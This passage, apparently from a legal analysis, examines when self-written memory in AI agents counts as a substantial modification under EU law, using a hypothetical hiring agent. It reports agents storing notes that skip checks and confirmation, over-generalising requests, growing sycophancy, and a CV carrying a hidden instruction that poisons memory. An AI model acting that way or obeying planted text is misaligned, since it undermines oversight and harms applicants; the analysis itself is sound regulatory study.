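Two of the draft's examples involve nearly the same technical change. In the first, a manufacturer sells a dashboard that displays data from factory machines, then releases a version that can also adjust and restart them. The Commission considers the dashboard substantially modified because the original risk assessment covered only monitoring, not control. In the second, a monitoring system is sold with automated control features switched off. The manufacturer's risk assessment expressly covers switching them on later, along with safeguards such as an operator override. When an update activates the features and the safeguards, the Commission does not consider the system substantially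 modified. IBF Solutions' *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide for machinery manufacturers, confirms that the final version still uses the change from monitoring to control as an example.

For less obvious cases, the draft suggests considering whether an update:

- introduces new threat vectors, such as an extra interface or a dependency on outside software
- enables new attack scenarios
- changes the likelihood of known attack scenarios, for example by weakening a safeguard
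- changes their potential impact, including how easily the manufacturer can detect an incident and recover from it.

A memory entry can meet the third of these without adding any feature. The notes in Liang and colleagues' experiment, for instance, made agents skip checks they had almost always carried out before. Schnurr thinks the AI Act should use the guidance's method but not its thresholds, since cybersecurity is only one of the high-risk requirements. For the hiring agent, the provider could replace "attack scenario" with "way in which an applicant could suffer harm", then ask whether the memory creates a new kind of unfair treatment or makes a known kind more likely or more serious.

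The size of a change does not determine whether it is substantial. In another of the draft's examples, a manufacturer adds a "remember me" feature that stores login tokens on the user's device. The feature is small, but the tokens could be stolen, and the original risk assessment did not consider this, so the Commission treats the product as substantially modified. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security firm's commentary on the final text, likewise concludes that neither the version number nor the amount of code settles the question. Arguing that a memory entry is only one line of text would therefore do little to help a provider show that the entry is not a substantial modification.

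#### Where the comparison breaks down

The draft's section on software updates is mainly meant for manufacturers that change their own products. Its examples all involve updates, not software that changes between them. If the provider added a memory to the hiring agent in an update, the guidance would be easy to apply, because storing information about applicants creates risks that an agent without a memory does not have. The guidance is much harder to apply to the three hundredth entry the agent writes in that memory. The provider could argue that writing the entry is just part of the function that was assessed, like the control features that the manufacturer in one example had planned to switch on, but that manufacturer knew what the features would do.

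The Cyber Resilience Act also assumes that copies of a program are the same. IBF Solutions explains that a company places an almost unlimited number of identical copies on the market at once when it first offers a program for download. A later version counts as newly placed on the market only if it is a substantial modification. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, adds that variants with different components, configurations or enabled functions are distinct products. The provider of two hiring agents with different memories supplied only one variant, though the agents might look like two.

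These rules also differ in that a modified product becomes a new product on the market only when someone makes it available. An agent that changes at an employer's office stays there, so nothing happens that could make it a new product. Article 43(4) of the AI Act avoids this problem by applying even if the system stays with its current deployer.

Many agents fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that, under the guidance, software that runs on the provider's servers and that customers use only through a browser is generally not a product. A hiring agent that the employer installs on its own computers would be covered. So would the provider's cloud service for that agent, if the agent needs the service to perform one of its functions.

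#### Deleting or moving the memory

The draft guidance is more useful on repairs. It generally does not treat a security update as a substantial modification, even if the update restricts a function to remove a weakness. By analogy, a provider should not need a new conformity assessment for deleting a biased rule from the hiring agent's memory.

A change meant to improve security can still be a substantial modification. In one of the draft's examples, a program encrypts files on the user's device, and the manufacturer fixes a flaw in it by sending all the files to its own servers for encryption. The Commission regards this as a substantial modification. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final text also mentions security updates that materially alter data flows or add interfaces reachable from outside, in ways the manufacturer had not foreseen in its risk assessment. Suppose the provider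 of the hiring agent moved the agent's memory for all 400 employers to a central database so that it could look for biased entries. This would help supervision, but a single intruder could then read every employer's notes about applicants. The provider should assess that risk before making the change.

When someone other than the original manufacturer modifies a product, the final guidance allows the new assessment to cover only the modified part if the change does not affect the cybersecurity of the whole product. IBF Solutions adds that the change must have clear boundaries. A stored script that converts dates into months of experience might pass this test, since an engineer can see its inputs and outputs. A note or rule usually would not, because it may influence any part of the answer.

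Manufacturers must keep their risk assessment and technical documentation accurate and up to date, whether or not an update is substantial. Articles 9 and 11 of the AI Act impose similar duties. Therefore, even if a provider correctly decides that its agent's memory needs no new conformity assessment, it must still determine how the memory has affected the risks.

### Product liability when a product keeps learning

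The new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) comes closest to saying that a product can substantially modify itself. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm caused by defective products, including software. It does not require an assessment before sale.

Where product-safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, the Directive uses it, so the AI Act's definition would normally apply to a high-risk AI system. Where that law sets no threshold, the Directive uses a test close to the Blue Guide's.

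Under Recital 40, if a substantial modification results from a software update or from "the continuous learning of an AI system", the product counts as made available when the modification happens. This closes the gap in the Cyber Resilience Act, where a copy that changes at the customer's premises never returns to the market. Under the recital, a modification also needs no human author or release date. The EU adopted the Directive only a few months after the AI Act, and it would be strange if learning could substantially modify a system for the purposes of compensation but never for safety.

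The recital does not define continuous learning, so a provider could still argue that the phrase means only updating weights. It also does not treat all learning as a substantial modification, and it gives no criteria for deciding which learning counts as one.

The date matters because an injured person's right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, and a substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product. Suppose a company sells a robot in January 2028 and the robot's learning substantially modifies it in June 2031. The period for harm caused by the modified robot would run until June 2041 instead of January 2038. The parties would have a reason to argue about the month in which the robot's memory changed substantially, and whoever had kept dated copies of the memory would be in a much better position to argue it.

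Liability under the EU Product Liability Directive does not depend on finding a substantial modification. When courts decide whether a product is defective, Article 7(2)(c) requires them to consider the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. An agent that writes its own scripts fits the phrase "acquire new features", even if a court finds that it does not "learn". Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. A manufacturer can therefore gain little by arguing that nobody could have predicted a particular memory entry, because it chose to design the agent with the ability to write unpredictable entries.

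This differs from the AI Act's exception for pre-determined changes, which benefits providers who plan changes in advance. Under the Directive, a careful plan may help show that the product was safe, but it does not excuse the manufacturer if the product is defective.

The Directive will rarely matter for the hiring agent, because a biased ranking seldom causes the kinds of harm it covers. These are death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for professional purposes. According to the recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not create liability on their own. An applicant who lost a job because of the agent's tie-breaking rule would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on equal treatment at work. The Directive's ideas about learning are still useful for interpreting the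 AI Act.

### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, defines substantial modification in Article 3(16). Schnurr cites this definition as a binding version of the Blue Guide's approach. It covers changes "by physical or digital means" that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also make certain further protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable.

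That last condition makes the definition narrower than the AI Act's, and it does not transfer well to software that ranks people, because a guard or brace cannot protect an applicant from a biased shortlist. One could compare a new filter on the agent's memory to a new guard, but under the AI Act a modification can be substantial whether or not the provider has to add anything.

The Regulation's rules on learning are more helpful, as they refer to machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". A rule that a machine writes for itself and then follows seems to be part of its logic, even if its model never changes. Where machine learning of this kind ensures a safety function, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near, an outside body must take part in the conformity assessment. The list of machinery that needs this assessment refers to "machine learning approaches",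 so a provider might still dispute whether that covers rules kept in a text file.

Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. The assessment must also set the limits of the safety functions. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard.

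For example, a warehouse robot that remembers which routes save time may store a shorter route between two shelves inside its fenced area, but not one that crosses an aisle where people walk. It also may not store a rule to brake later because braking has so far been unnecessary. The manufacturer has to build the robot so that no route it learns can cross the boundary, but does not have to predict the routes.

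A hiring agent could have a boundary of this kind around its tasks and tools, for example by having no access to social media. Fairness is harder to enforce this way. A sensor can check at any moment whether a robot has left its area, but a gap between men and women only becomes visible over many rankings, each of which may look fine on its own. The provider would have to test the agent regularly instead, which is weaker protection because the agent can do harm between tests.

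### Change plans for medical software

#### The American plan

The United States has the most developed system for approving changes before they happen. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

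- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, including its data management, retraining, performance tests and update procedures.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

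Suppose a program checks brain scans for signs of bleeding. Its manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new scanners and plans to retrain the program on images from those scanners. The manufacturer would name this change in the description. In the protocol, it would state how many new images it needs, which test images it will keep apart from the training data, and how many bleeds the retrained program must detect before release. In the impact assessment, it would consider whether improving results on new scanners might worsen them for patients examined on old ones.

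The guidance also allows a plan to include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between sites, for example because hospitals have different patients. The manufacturer must say which kind it proposes. Both features make agent memory hard to fit under the AI Act, and the memory of a hiring agent that adapts to each employer has both. Since the guidance allows them, neither is a reason in principle to exclude memory from a system of advance approval.

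However, the FDA expects the listed changes to be specific, and the manufacturer must be able to verify and validate them. The changes should generally keep the device within its intended use. A description such as "The software will learn from each hospital" would fail for the same reason as the open declaration in the previous section. Adjusting one threshold within a tested range is much easier to describe than the free text an agent may write about its users.

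The AI Act's exception has no clear counterpart to the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer must consider the changes both individually and together. For memory, this is probably the most useful part of the American system, because two entries that are harmless separately can do damage in combination. The hiring agent might store one rule to prefer recent experience and another to count only full-time work. Each could be reasonable for a particular job, but together they lower the ranking of parents who have worked part-time.

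The comparison is weakest on who checks the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer may rely on it, while the hiring agent's provider assesses and approves the plan it wrote itself. Without outside review, an equally detailed plan would give applicants less protection.

#### The European guidance

The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities work with the Commission, issued the EU's medical device guidance, MDCG 2020-3, and first revised it in 2023. Schnurr recommends the guidance as a model because it combines a flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant software changes. A new algorithm or diagnostic function tends to count as significant, while correcting an error that poses no safety risk tends not to.

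The flowchart also treats a change as significant if a closed-loop algorithm replaces an input the user previously had to give. Liang and colleagues' agents did something similar when they stored notes not to ask for confirmation. In such a case, the flowchart could catch a harmful entry that looks trivial as text. It would be less useful for most entries. A note about a manager's preferences, for example, is neither an algorithm nor a correction, and its effect may become clear only in tests.

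MDCG 2020-3 helps manufacturers decide whether a device certified under the older EU directives can keep its transitional treatment, which it loses after a significant change in design or intended purpose. It is closer to Article 111(2) of the AI Act than to Article 43(4), because Article 111(2) ends the grace period for older AI systems after significant changes in their designs. If the Commission wrote a similar flowchart for Article 111(2), it could settle whether a growing memory is part of a system's design.

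### Content, process or limits?

These regimes can also help in choosing among the three readings of "pre-determined". The first requires the provider to settle the content of each change, the second the learning process, and the third the limits on its effects.

| Rules | What the manufacturer settles in advance | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act guidance | New functions and the risks they bring | Limits, although its examples name each function |
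| Product Liability Directive | No advance plan protects the manufacturer from liability | None |
| Machinery Regulation | The machine's task, its movement space and the limits of its safety functions | Limits |
| FDA change plans | Specific changes, the method of making them and the tests they must pass | All three together |
| MDCG 2020-3 | Nothing, since it sorts changes by type when they occur | None, although sorting by type is nearest to content |

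None of these rules treats a description of the learning process as enough. This is the clearest lesson for the AI Act, and it counts against a provider that documents its memory software in detail but sets no limit on the results. The Machinery Regulation best supports the limits reading because it is EU law, expressly covers behaviour that evolves after sale, and lets a machine learn things its manufacturer did not predict.

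The FDA's system is the main reason for caution. It also sets limits, which are tests that a change must pass, but the FDA expects the manufacturer to name the changes as well. A court that followed this model could decide that limits alone are not enough, and that an agent's memory qualifies only if the provider restricts it to a short list of entry types. The bounded declaration for the hiring agent would come fairly close to that standard, but the provider would still have to add an assessment of what the permitted entries might do in combination.

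## What if memory takes an agent into new uses, and who is responsible?

An agent's provider states the agent's purpose in the brochure, instructions and technical file. The notes that the agent writes for itself cannot change those documents, but they can lead it into work that none of them mentions. Because a changed purpose is enough for a substantial modification, it matters whether the purpose can change while the documents stay the same.

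Suppose a manager in Lyon asks the hiring agent how a temporary worker compares with the latest applicants. The agent answers and stores a note that managers there like to see current staff in the ranking. From then on it adds temporary workers to every list, and the managers begin to use the lists to decide whose contract to renew. The provider's documents mention only applicants, and the provider never tested the agent on decisions about existing staff, which come under a different entry in Annex III, point 4(b).

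### Purpose on paper and purpose in practice

Formally, only the actual use has changed, because the intended purpose is what the provider's own materials state. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats in a recital on safety components that the provider determines the intended purpose. The Act classes predictable uses outside that purpose as "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider must consider such misuse in its risk management, so it still cannot ignore the lists in Lyon.

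The Omnibus also supports this side. Its new ban on AI-generated intimate images covers systems intended to produce them. It also covers systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. The legislator can evidently extend a rule beyond the provider's intentions when it wants to, and the purpose condition in Article 3(23) contains no similar extension.

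On the functional answer, a system's purpose changes once the system regularly does something that nobody assessed. The best support for this view is Article 25(1)(c), under which a deployer or other third party can "modify the intended purpose" of a system. A deployer cannot edit the provider's documents, so the purpose must be able to change while the documents stay the same. In Schnurr's example, a company licenses a general chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose, even if it has made no technical changes.

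In that case, however, someone made a decision, and a company can intend a use in a way that a memory file cannot. If frequency alone were enough, a provider's intended purpose could change through behaviour that neither the provider nor the customer wanted or knew about, and it would be hard to call such a purpose "intended".

A reading between the two seems best, in which the purpose changes when a person with control over the use knows about it and lets it continue. In Lyon, neither the note nor the first list that included temporary workers would change the purpose, but the managers' reliance on the lists would, once the employer knew of it and let it continue. The Act does not contain this test. One weakness of the test is that an employer that never looks at the agent's work could claim the old purpose for longest. An authority could reply that the employer has a duty to monitor the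 agent and should have noticed. The other condition in Article 3(23) could also still apply, since an agent that compares staff using a method designed for applicants may well be less accurate or more biased.

Not every extension of a use is substantial. Schnurr thinks we can assume that a shift from one listed use in Annex III to another is, and the lists in Lyon involve such a shift. He finds expansion within a single listed use, such as a retailer's move from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies, more ambiguous and wants official guidance.

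### What the draft classification guidelines say

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss intended purpose at length, but to explain when a system is high-risk in the first place. They do not discuss modifications. On the whole they favour the formal answer, because they equate intended use with the purpose that the provider defines and expect the provider to assess it before sale. Arthur Cox, a law firm, concludes that a system can be high-risk without anyone actually using it. Actual use may still matter during the rest of the system's life, but the draft gives little support to an argument based on it.

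Under paragraph 12 of the draft, a provider cannot exclude high-risk uses through its terms of service alone if its examples or product positioning promote them. For example, excluding "decisions about employees" in the small print would not be enough if a sales video showed the agent comparing staff for promotion. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

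Suppose the provider advertises that its agent "learns whatever your HR team needs". The Commission would probably read that as including decisions about existing staff. The lists in Lyon would then not modify the agent's purpose, which included them from the start. The provider's problem would instead be that it had assessed less than it advertised. A narrow and consistent description gives the provider a clearer purpose to defend, but also makes it easier to show later that the agent has gone beyond that purpose.

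An employer could not avoid the high-risk classification by pointing out that a manager makes the final decision. According to the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a purpose falls within Annex III. It matters only for Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks. A system that profiles people cannot use that exemption, and one that scores named workers on their record would usually be profiling them. A system that was exempt when sold could therefore lose its exemption because of its memory, for example if a tool sold to put CVs into a common format began storing judgements about the people in them. Schnurr notes that Article 80 gives authorities a procedure for systems that a provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk.

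#### Several agents with one memory

Under the draft, systems with joint outputs can count as one system. The same rule covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Components that do only procedural or preparatory work can stay outside this rule if they are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision. Freshfields, another law firm, calls this a limited carve-out.

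An agent that books interviews is a good candidate for the carve-out as long as it only finds free times. But suppose it starts sharing a memory with a second agent that ranks applicants. The booking agent stores a note that an applicant changed her appointment twice, and the ranking agent treats it as a sign of unreliability. The booking agent's output now influences the ranking, although neither program has changed and each agent still does the job it was sold for. On the draft's reasoning, an authority should look at the two together. A provider that wants to keep them separate should also separate their memories.

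This helps only to a limited extent because the draft refers to an *intended* high-risk purpose. If two ordinary office agents gradually start assessing people through notes they exchange, they could be viewed as one system under the draft, but it still leaves open whose intention made that system high-risk.

#### Status of the guidelines

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and kept the consultation open until 23 July. In September, the Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described the text as a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In a footnote to the draft, the Commission announces separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be the natural place to explain when a third party modifies an AI system's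 purpose.

### The assistant that was never high-risk

A general-purpose assistant is a harder case than the hiring agent, because no one has assessed it for a high-risk use. Schnurr describes a company that licenses such an assistant for all its employees. Its HR staff still rank applicants by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare skills and degrees systematically. He finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to make the company the provider of a high-risk system. The same doubt arises at a university whose teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers themselves. A low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, which Schnurr considers inconsistent with a law meant to be proportionate to risk.

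Memory can make these cases much like the one where a company deliberately builds a ranking tool. Suppose the assistant stores the criteria from one comparison as a note, then writes a skill that applies them. Two months later, the assistant returns a ranked shortlist with reasons whenever someone drops a folder of CVs into the shared drive. The only difference from the purpose-built tool is that no one at the company designed it, and an applicant could not tell the two apart.

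Schnurr points out that the rules on substantial modification do not apply here in the same way, because the assistant never had an initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. That leaves Article 25(1)(c), which makes a third party the provider if it modifies the purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk. The provision presupposes that someone modified the purpose. Schnurr writes that it is "not well-suited" to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. He asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the provider and the organisation in which the agent operates, including when the purpose shifts gradually through the everyday actions of staff.

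One could hold the original provider responsible if it marketed the assistant for every kind of office work without excluding high-risk uses. Under the draft guidelines, that assistant would have been high-risk from the start, and its lack of a baseline would be the provider's own omission. This approach avoids the question of who changed the purpose, but it fails if the provider excluded recruitment clearly and in all its materials, as a careful provider will.

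Only the company could then plausibly be the provider, and it becomes the provider once it knowingly relies on the shortlists. Until then, the assistant may be ranking applicants without legally being a high-risk system, because nobody intends it to rank them. Equal treatment and data protection law still protect the applicants, but the AI Act's testing and oversight requirements do not. Only the legislator, or a bold interpretation by the Court of Justice, could close this gap completely.

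### Who makes a modification that nobody decided on?

Under Article 25(1)(b), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the current text). An employer that does this takes on the provider's obligations under Article 16, including the conformity assessment and the technical documentation, for software it did not write. The firm that sold the agent stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", which presumably means the modified copy and not those of its other customers.

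The duty under Article 43(4) to repeat the assessment depends only on whether a substantial modification has occurred. Article 25(1)(b) applies only if a third party made the modification. If none did, the original provider remains responsible by default, because nothing in Article 25 relieves it. This default is the best starting point for modifications through memory, since it is often doubtful that anyone made them.

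The provider cannot simply shift the responsibility by contract. Article 25(1)(a), which covers companies that put their own name on a high-risk system, allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently, but points (b) and (c) contain no such wording. A clause that makes the customer "responsible for everything the agent remembers" may determine who ultimately pays, but it should not determine whom an authority treats as the provider.

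People disagree about who is responsible for an AI system even when memory isn't involved. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitral institutions told the Commission in July 2026 that its draft risked imposing duties on the wrong actors. When AI helps in an arbitration, the user could be the institution that administers the case, the tribunal that decides it, or both. When an agent's memory is involved, responsibility depends largely on how the memory entry was created.

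#### The agent, unprompted

An agent might review its own work overnight and write a rule that nobody asked for. The agent cannot be the third party in Article 25, because it has no legal personality and could not carry out a provider's obligations. The provider designed the memory, decided when the agent may write to it and chose to sell it in that form, so it seems right that the provider remains responsible by default.

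The provider could argue that the employer supplied everything the agent learned from. The agent would not have written its note about retail experience without the manager's four rejections in Lyon. But the employer was using the agent in the ordinary way, and the Act requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. It would be strange if following them made the employer the provider. The position changes if the employer switched the memory on for jobs where the instructions required it to be off.

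#### The agent, at a user's request

A recruiter works under the employer's authority, so her request to the agent counts as the employer's act. If she deliberately changes what the agent does, for example by telling it to include temporary workers in its rankings every month, there is a good case that the employer made the modification. The provider can also argue that it had no say in the request.

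The employer may answer that it gave instructions through a chat window the provider supplied for that purpose, much like the settings screen in one of Schnurr's open cases. The recruiter may also not have realised that the agent would keep her words after the session, or how it would interpret them. In Liang and colleagues' rating exercise, most of the notes were broader than the instructions they were based on.

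Suppose she says, about one vacancy for a delivery driver, "Leave out anyone without a driving licence." The agent stores "Leave out applicants without a driving licence" and applies this to shop jobs as well, where it excludes people who cannot drive because of epilepsy or poor sight. Let R be the cases that the request covered and E the cases in which the stored entry takes effect. R contains one vacancy and E contains all of them. The unlawful effect arises only in

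E ∖ R

which means the cases in E that are not in R. The agent's generalisation produced that effect, so responsibility should stay with the provider. If the request itself had covered every vacancy, the employer would be the better candidate. This way of dividing responsibility is a proposal, and it works only if someone has kept both the request and the entry.

#### A deployer's administrator

Article 25(1)(b) applies most clearly when an administrator opens the memory file and types in a rule for choosing staff to promote, because a person acting for the employer has deliberately changed how the system works. Who typed the rule matters more here than whether it resembles something the agent might have written.

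Even this case is open to dispute. If the provider supplied a memory editor and tested the kinds of rules that customers may enter, an edit of a tested kind was foreseen and is not a substantial modification. An administrator who deletes a biased entry, as recommended in the instructions, is carrying out oversight. But deletion can do harm, for example if the deleted entry was a rule to consult the recruiter whenever the dates on a CV conflict.

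An administrator may also read a biased entry and leave it there. Doing nothing is hard to describe as *making* a change, so the original provider should remain the provider, though the employer might still have breached its duty to monitor. An employer that keeps the entry because it likes the results comes closer to adopting the change as its own.

#### An outsider

An applicant could hide a sentence in a CV that tells the agent to remember graduates of a certain university as outstanding. If the agent stores it, the applicant has caused the modification more directly than anyone else. A literal reading of "other third-party" would even make the applicant the provider of a high-risk AI system, who would have to carry out a conformity assessment. Under Article 25(2), the firm that sold the agent would then no longer be responsible for that copy, even though its product failed to resist the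 attack.

The words should therefore cover only those who take part in supplying or using the system. The heading of Article 25 supports this reading because it refers to responsibilities "along the AI value chain", and an attacker is not part of that chain. The provider remains responsible for the system, including its resistance to such attacks under Article 15. Because the agent is meant to receive CVs from strangers, the provider would have a weak objection if it argued that the employer let the CV in. The objection would be stronger if an intruder reached the memory file because the employer had left its server unprotected. The employer would then be responsible for its poor security, but would not become the provider as a result.

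### What the original provider owes its successor

An employer that becomes the provider has the agent's memory but usually cannot inspect the model or the original test results. Its supplier has those and may never have seen the memory. Neither could assess the modified agent alone. Article 25(2) therefore obliges the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one, and the Digital Omnibus has spelled out what this includes:

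- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For an agent with memory, a known failure mode might be that it tends to turn one user's remark into a general rule. Technical access should let the employer run the agent, with its memory loaded, on test applications. Article 25 also protects trade secrets and other confidential information, so the employer cannot expect to get all the source code. The amendment resolves some of the questions Schnurr raised in June about the scope of the duty, but it still does not specify how much access is enough.

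The duties to cooperate and hand over documents do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption can help the seller of a general-purpose assistant, but it is of little help to the seller of a hiring agent, which was already high-risk. Read literally, the exemption cancels the whole paragraph of the Act, including the sentence that ends the original provider's role. But the words that follow mention only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, so the exemption more likely covers only those duties.

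Schnurr asks what form such a restriction must take and whether the provider has to back it with technical safeguards. For an agent that writes its own rules, a sentence in the manual does little by itself, and a block on storing entries that rate people would be more convincing. He also notes that a restriction may not end the seller's involvement, because Article 25(4) separately requires suppliers of systems and components used in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help they will give. Article 25(4) has no exemption for sellers that have prohibited high-risk use.

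### What the employer must do without becoming the provider

In most cases the employer will remain a deployer, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out a deployer's duties. The employer must use the agent according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think using the agent as instructed may create a risk covered by Article 79, it must inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority without undue delay, and stop using the agent.

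Using an agent outside its instructions breaches these duties but does not necessarily modify the agent. A recruiter who asks it once for an opinion on a colleague has misused it. If the agent stores the request and assesses the colleague again every month, the misuse can become a change of purpose. An employer that corrects the first incident and deletes the stored request will usually avoid the harder question of whether the agent's purpose has changed.

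Article 26(4) requires a deployer to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, to the extent that it controls them. If memory is data, as providers may prefer to argue, the employer could be responsible for its quality. Four rejected applicants in Lyon are not a representative sample. But an employer that cannot open the memory or delete an entry has very little control over it, and its duty is limited accordingly. The provider therefore cannot easily keep the memory closed and blame the employer for what is in it.

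The managers in Lyon might also overlook a duty that arises when the agent moves from applicants to existing staff. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives *before* using a high-risk system at the workplace. A company that bought the agent only to rank outside applicants may never have told its temporary workers about it. If the agent starts to rank them because of a note, the employer may be in breach from the first list, even if its supplier remains the provider.

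### Memory that the provider cannot see

The default rule leaves the provider responsible for many entries it has never read. If the agent runs on the employer's own computers, the memory stays there. It may contain personal data about applicants and candid remarks about managers, so the employer has good reasons not to share it. Schnurr observes that even a provider with few customers may know little about how they use its system, and that the Act does not appear to require a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider. An employer could become the new provider under Article 25 while the original provider still believed it was responsible.

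A change can be a substantial modification even if the provider doesn't know about it, because Article 43(4) does not mention the provider's knowledge. Not knowing can still affect the penalty, since Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent. A provider that chose a design that kept it from learning anything about its customers' copies would struggle to show that it had taken care, while one that had asked for test results and received false ones would be in a much better position.

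Authorities can reasonably expect more from providers that keep more control. The European Parliament and Council took this approach in their recital on the ban on intimate images, which mentions that providers with effective control, for instance through a web interface, may monitor and report misuse. By analogy, a provider that hosts the hiring agent's memory on its own servers should do more than one that sells a program for the customer to install. The second provider can still make reporting part of the contract. It can then learn, without reading the note about the temporary workers in Lyon, that the agent has begun to rank people who never applied for a job.

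## How would the rules apply to one hiring agent's memory?

Two of seven typical entries in the hiring agent's memory are harmless on almost any reading of the AI Act. A third, a program that scores current staff for promotion, is very probably a substantial modification once the employer uses it. How the Act treats the other four depends on what the provider documented before sale and on disputed readings of the Act. No authority or court has ruled on such a case, so these conclusions are the author's own application of the Act.

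The copy in question has been at work in Lyon for six months, ranking applicants for shop and warehouse jobs. Each entry faces the same four questions:

1. Does it change the system?
2. Did the provider foresee and document the change?
3. Which requirement does it affect, or does it modify the intended purpose?
4. What follows?

The answer to the second question depends on which declaration the provider filed. In the open declaration, the provider promises only that the agent learns from experience and adapts its rankings to the employer's needs. In the bounded declaration, the provider lists what the agent may store and sets limits that the agent must meet in tests.

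### A manager's Fridays and a format for summaries

The first entry reads "The manager in Lyon is away on Fridays", and the agent uses it to book interviews on other days. The note does not affect how the agent judges anyone, so it is not a change to the system. Neither declaration covers it, since the bounded one permits only job requirements, equivalent qualifications and scripts for dates. However, the provider does not have to act, because the note does not affect any of the Act's requirements. The provider might still add scheduling notes to its list at the next assessment.

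This answer assumes that the agent uses the note only for its diary. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that agents with memory use stored items in unrelated tasks, because they often have no reliable way to reject an item that resembles the request but does not fit it. If the agent retrieved the note while ranking applicants and marked down those who cannot work on Fridays, the note would change the standard for everyone. Some of those marked down would be unavailable for religious reasons.

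The second entry records that a recruiter likes summaries of five bullet points, with strengths first. It applies to every future applicant, so it is more like a setting than a note about one person, but it doesn't change how the agent ranks applicants. A provider that offers a choice of formats has foreseen this kind of preference. The requirement to check is human oversight, because under Article 14(4), in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the people who oversee the agent must be able to interpret its output correctly. They can do that with five bullet points, but might not be able to if the format left no room for doubts, such as conflicting dates or a missing reference. As written, the entry needs no new assessment.

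Preferences can still have side effects. In tests reported in *Beyond Similarity*, the average sycophancy failure rate was 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. The paper attributes the rise to stored user beliefs, not to formats, but a provider would be wise to also test the agent with ordinary preferences loaded.

### A rule against long career gaps

The third entry is a rule: "Rank applicants with a career gap of more than a year below the others." The agent might have inferred it after a manager passed over two such applicants. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) studies hiring assistants that work over many sessions, and separately scores how well they recognise a recruiter's strict constraints and flexible requirements. An agent that confuses the two can turn a mild preference into a firm rule.

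The rule changes the system, because it can reverse the order of any two applicants when only one of them has a gap.

#### What each declaration covers

On the better reading of "foreseen", the open declaration does not cover marking down career gaps, because nobody reading it would learn that the agent may penalise them, and the provider did not test for it. The provider would argue that penalising gaps is one way of adapting rankings to the employer's needs, which might be enough on a literal reading.

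The provider cannot make this argument with the bounded declaration. It listed gaps in employment among the things the agent may not store, so it foresaw the danger and ruled the change out. Even a reading that requires only a documented learning process would not help the provider, because the agent could store the rule only if that process had failed.

#### What the rule affects

Articles 9 and 15 apply to the rule more directly than Article 10 does. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to fundamental rights, and Article 15 sets requirements on accuracy and feedback loops. Article 10, on data governance, applies only by analogy, because the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and a memory entry isn't used to fit any. Article 10 does require test data to represent the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and a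 test set with hardly any career gaps would miss the rule's effect.

How far the rule disadvantages women depends on how common gaps are. Let w and m be the shares of equally qualified women and men who have a long gap. Let q be the share of applicants without a gap who reach the shortlist, and p the share of those with one. If sex plays no other part, the rule puts men ahead by

(w − m)(q − p)

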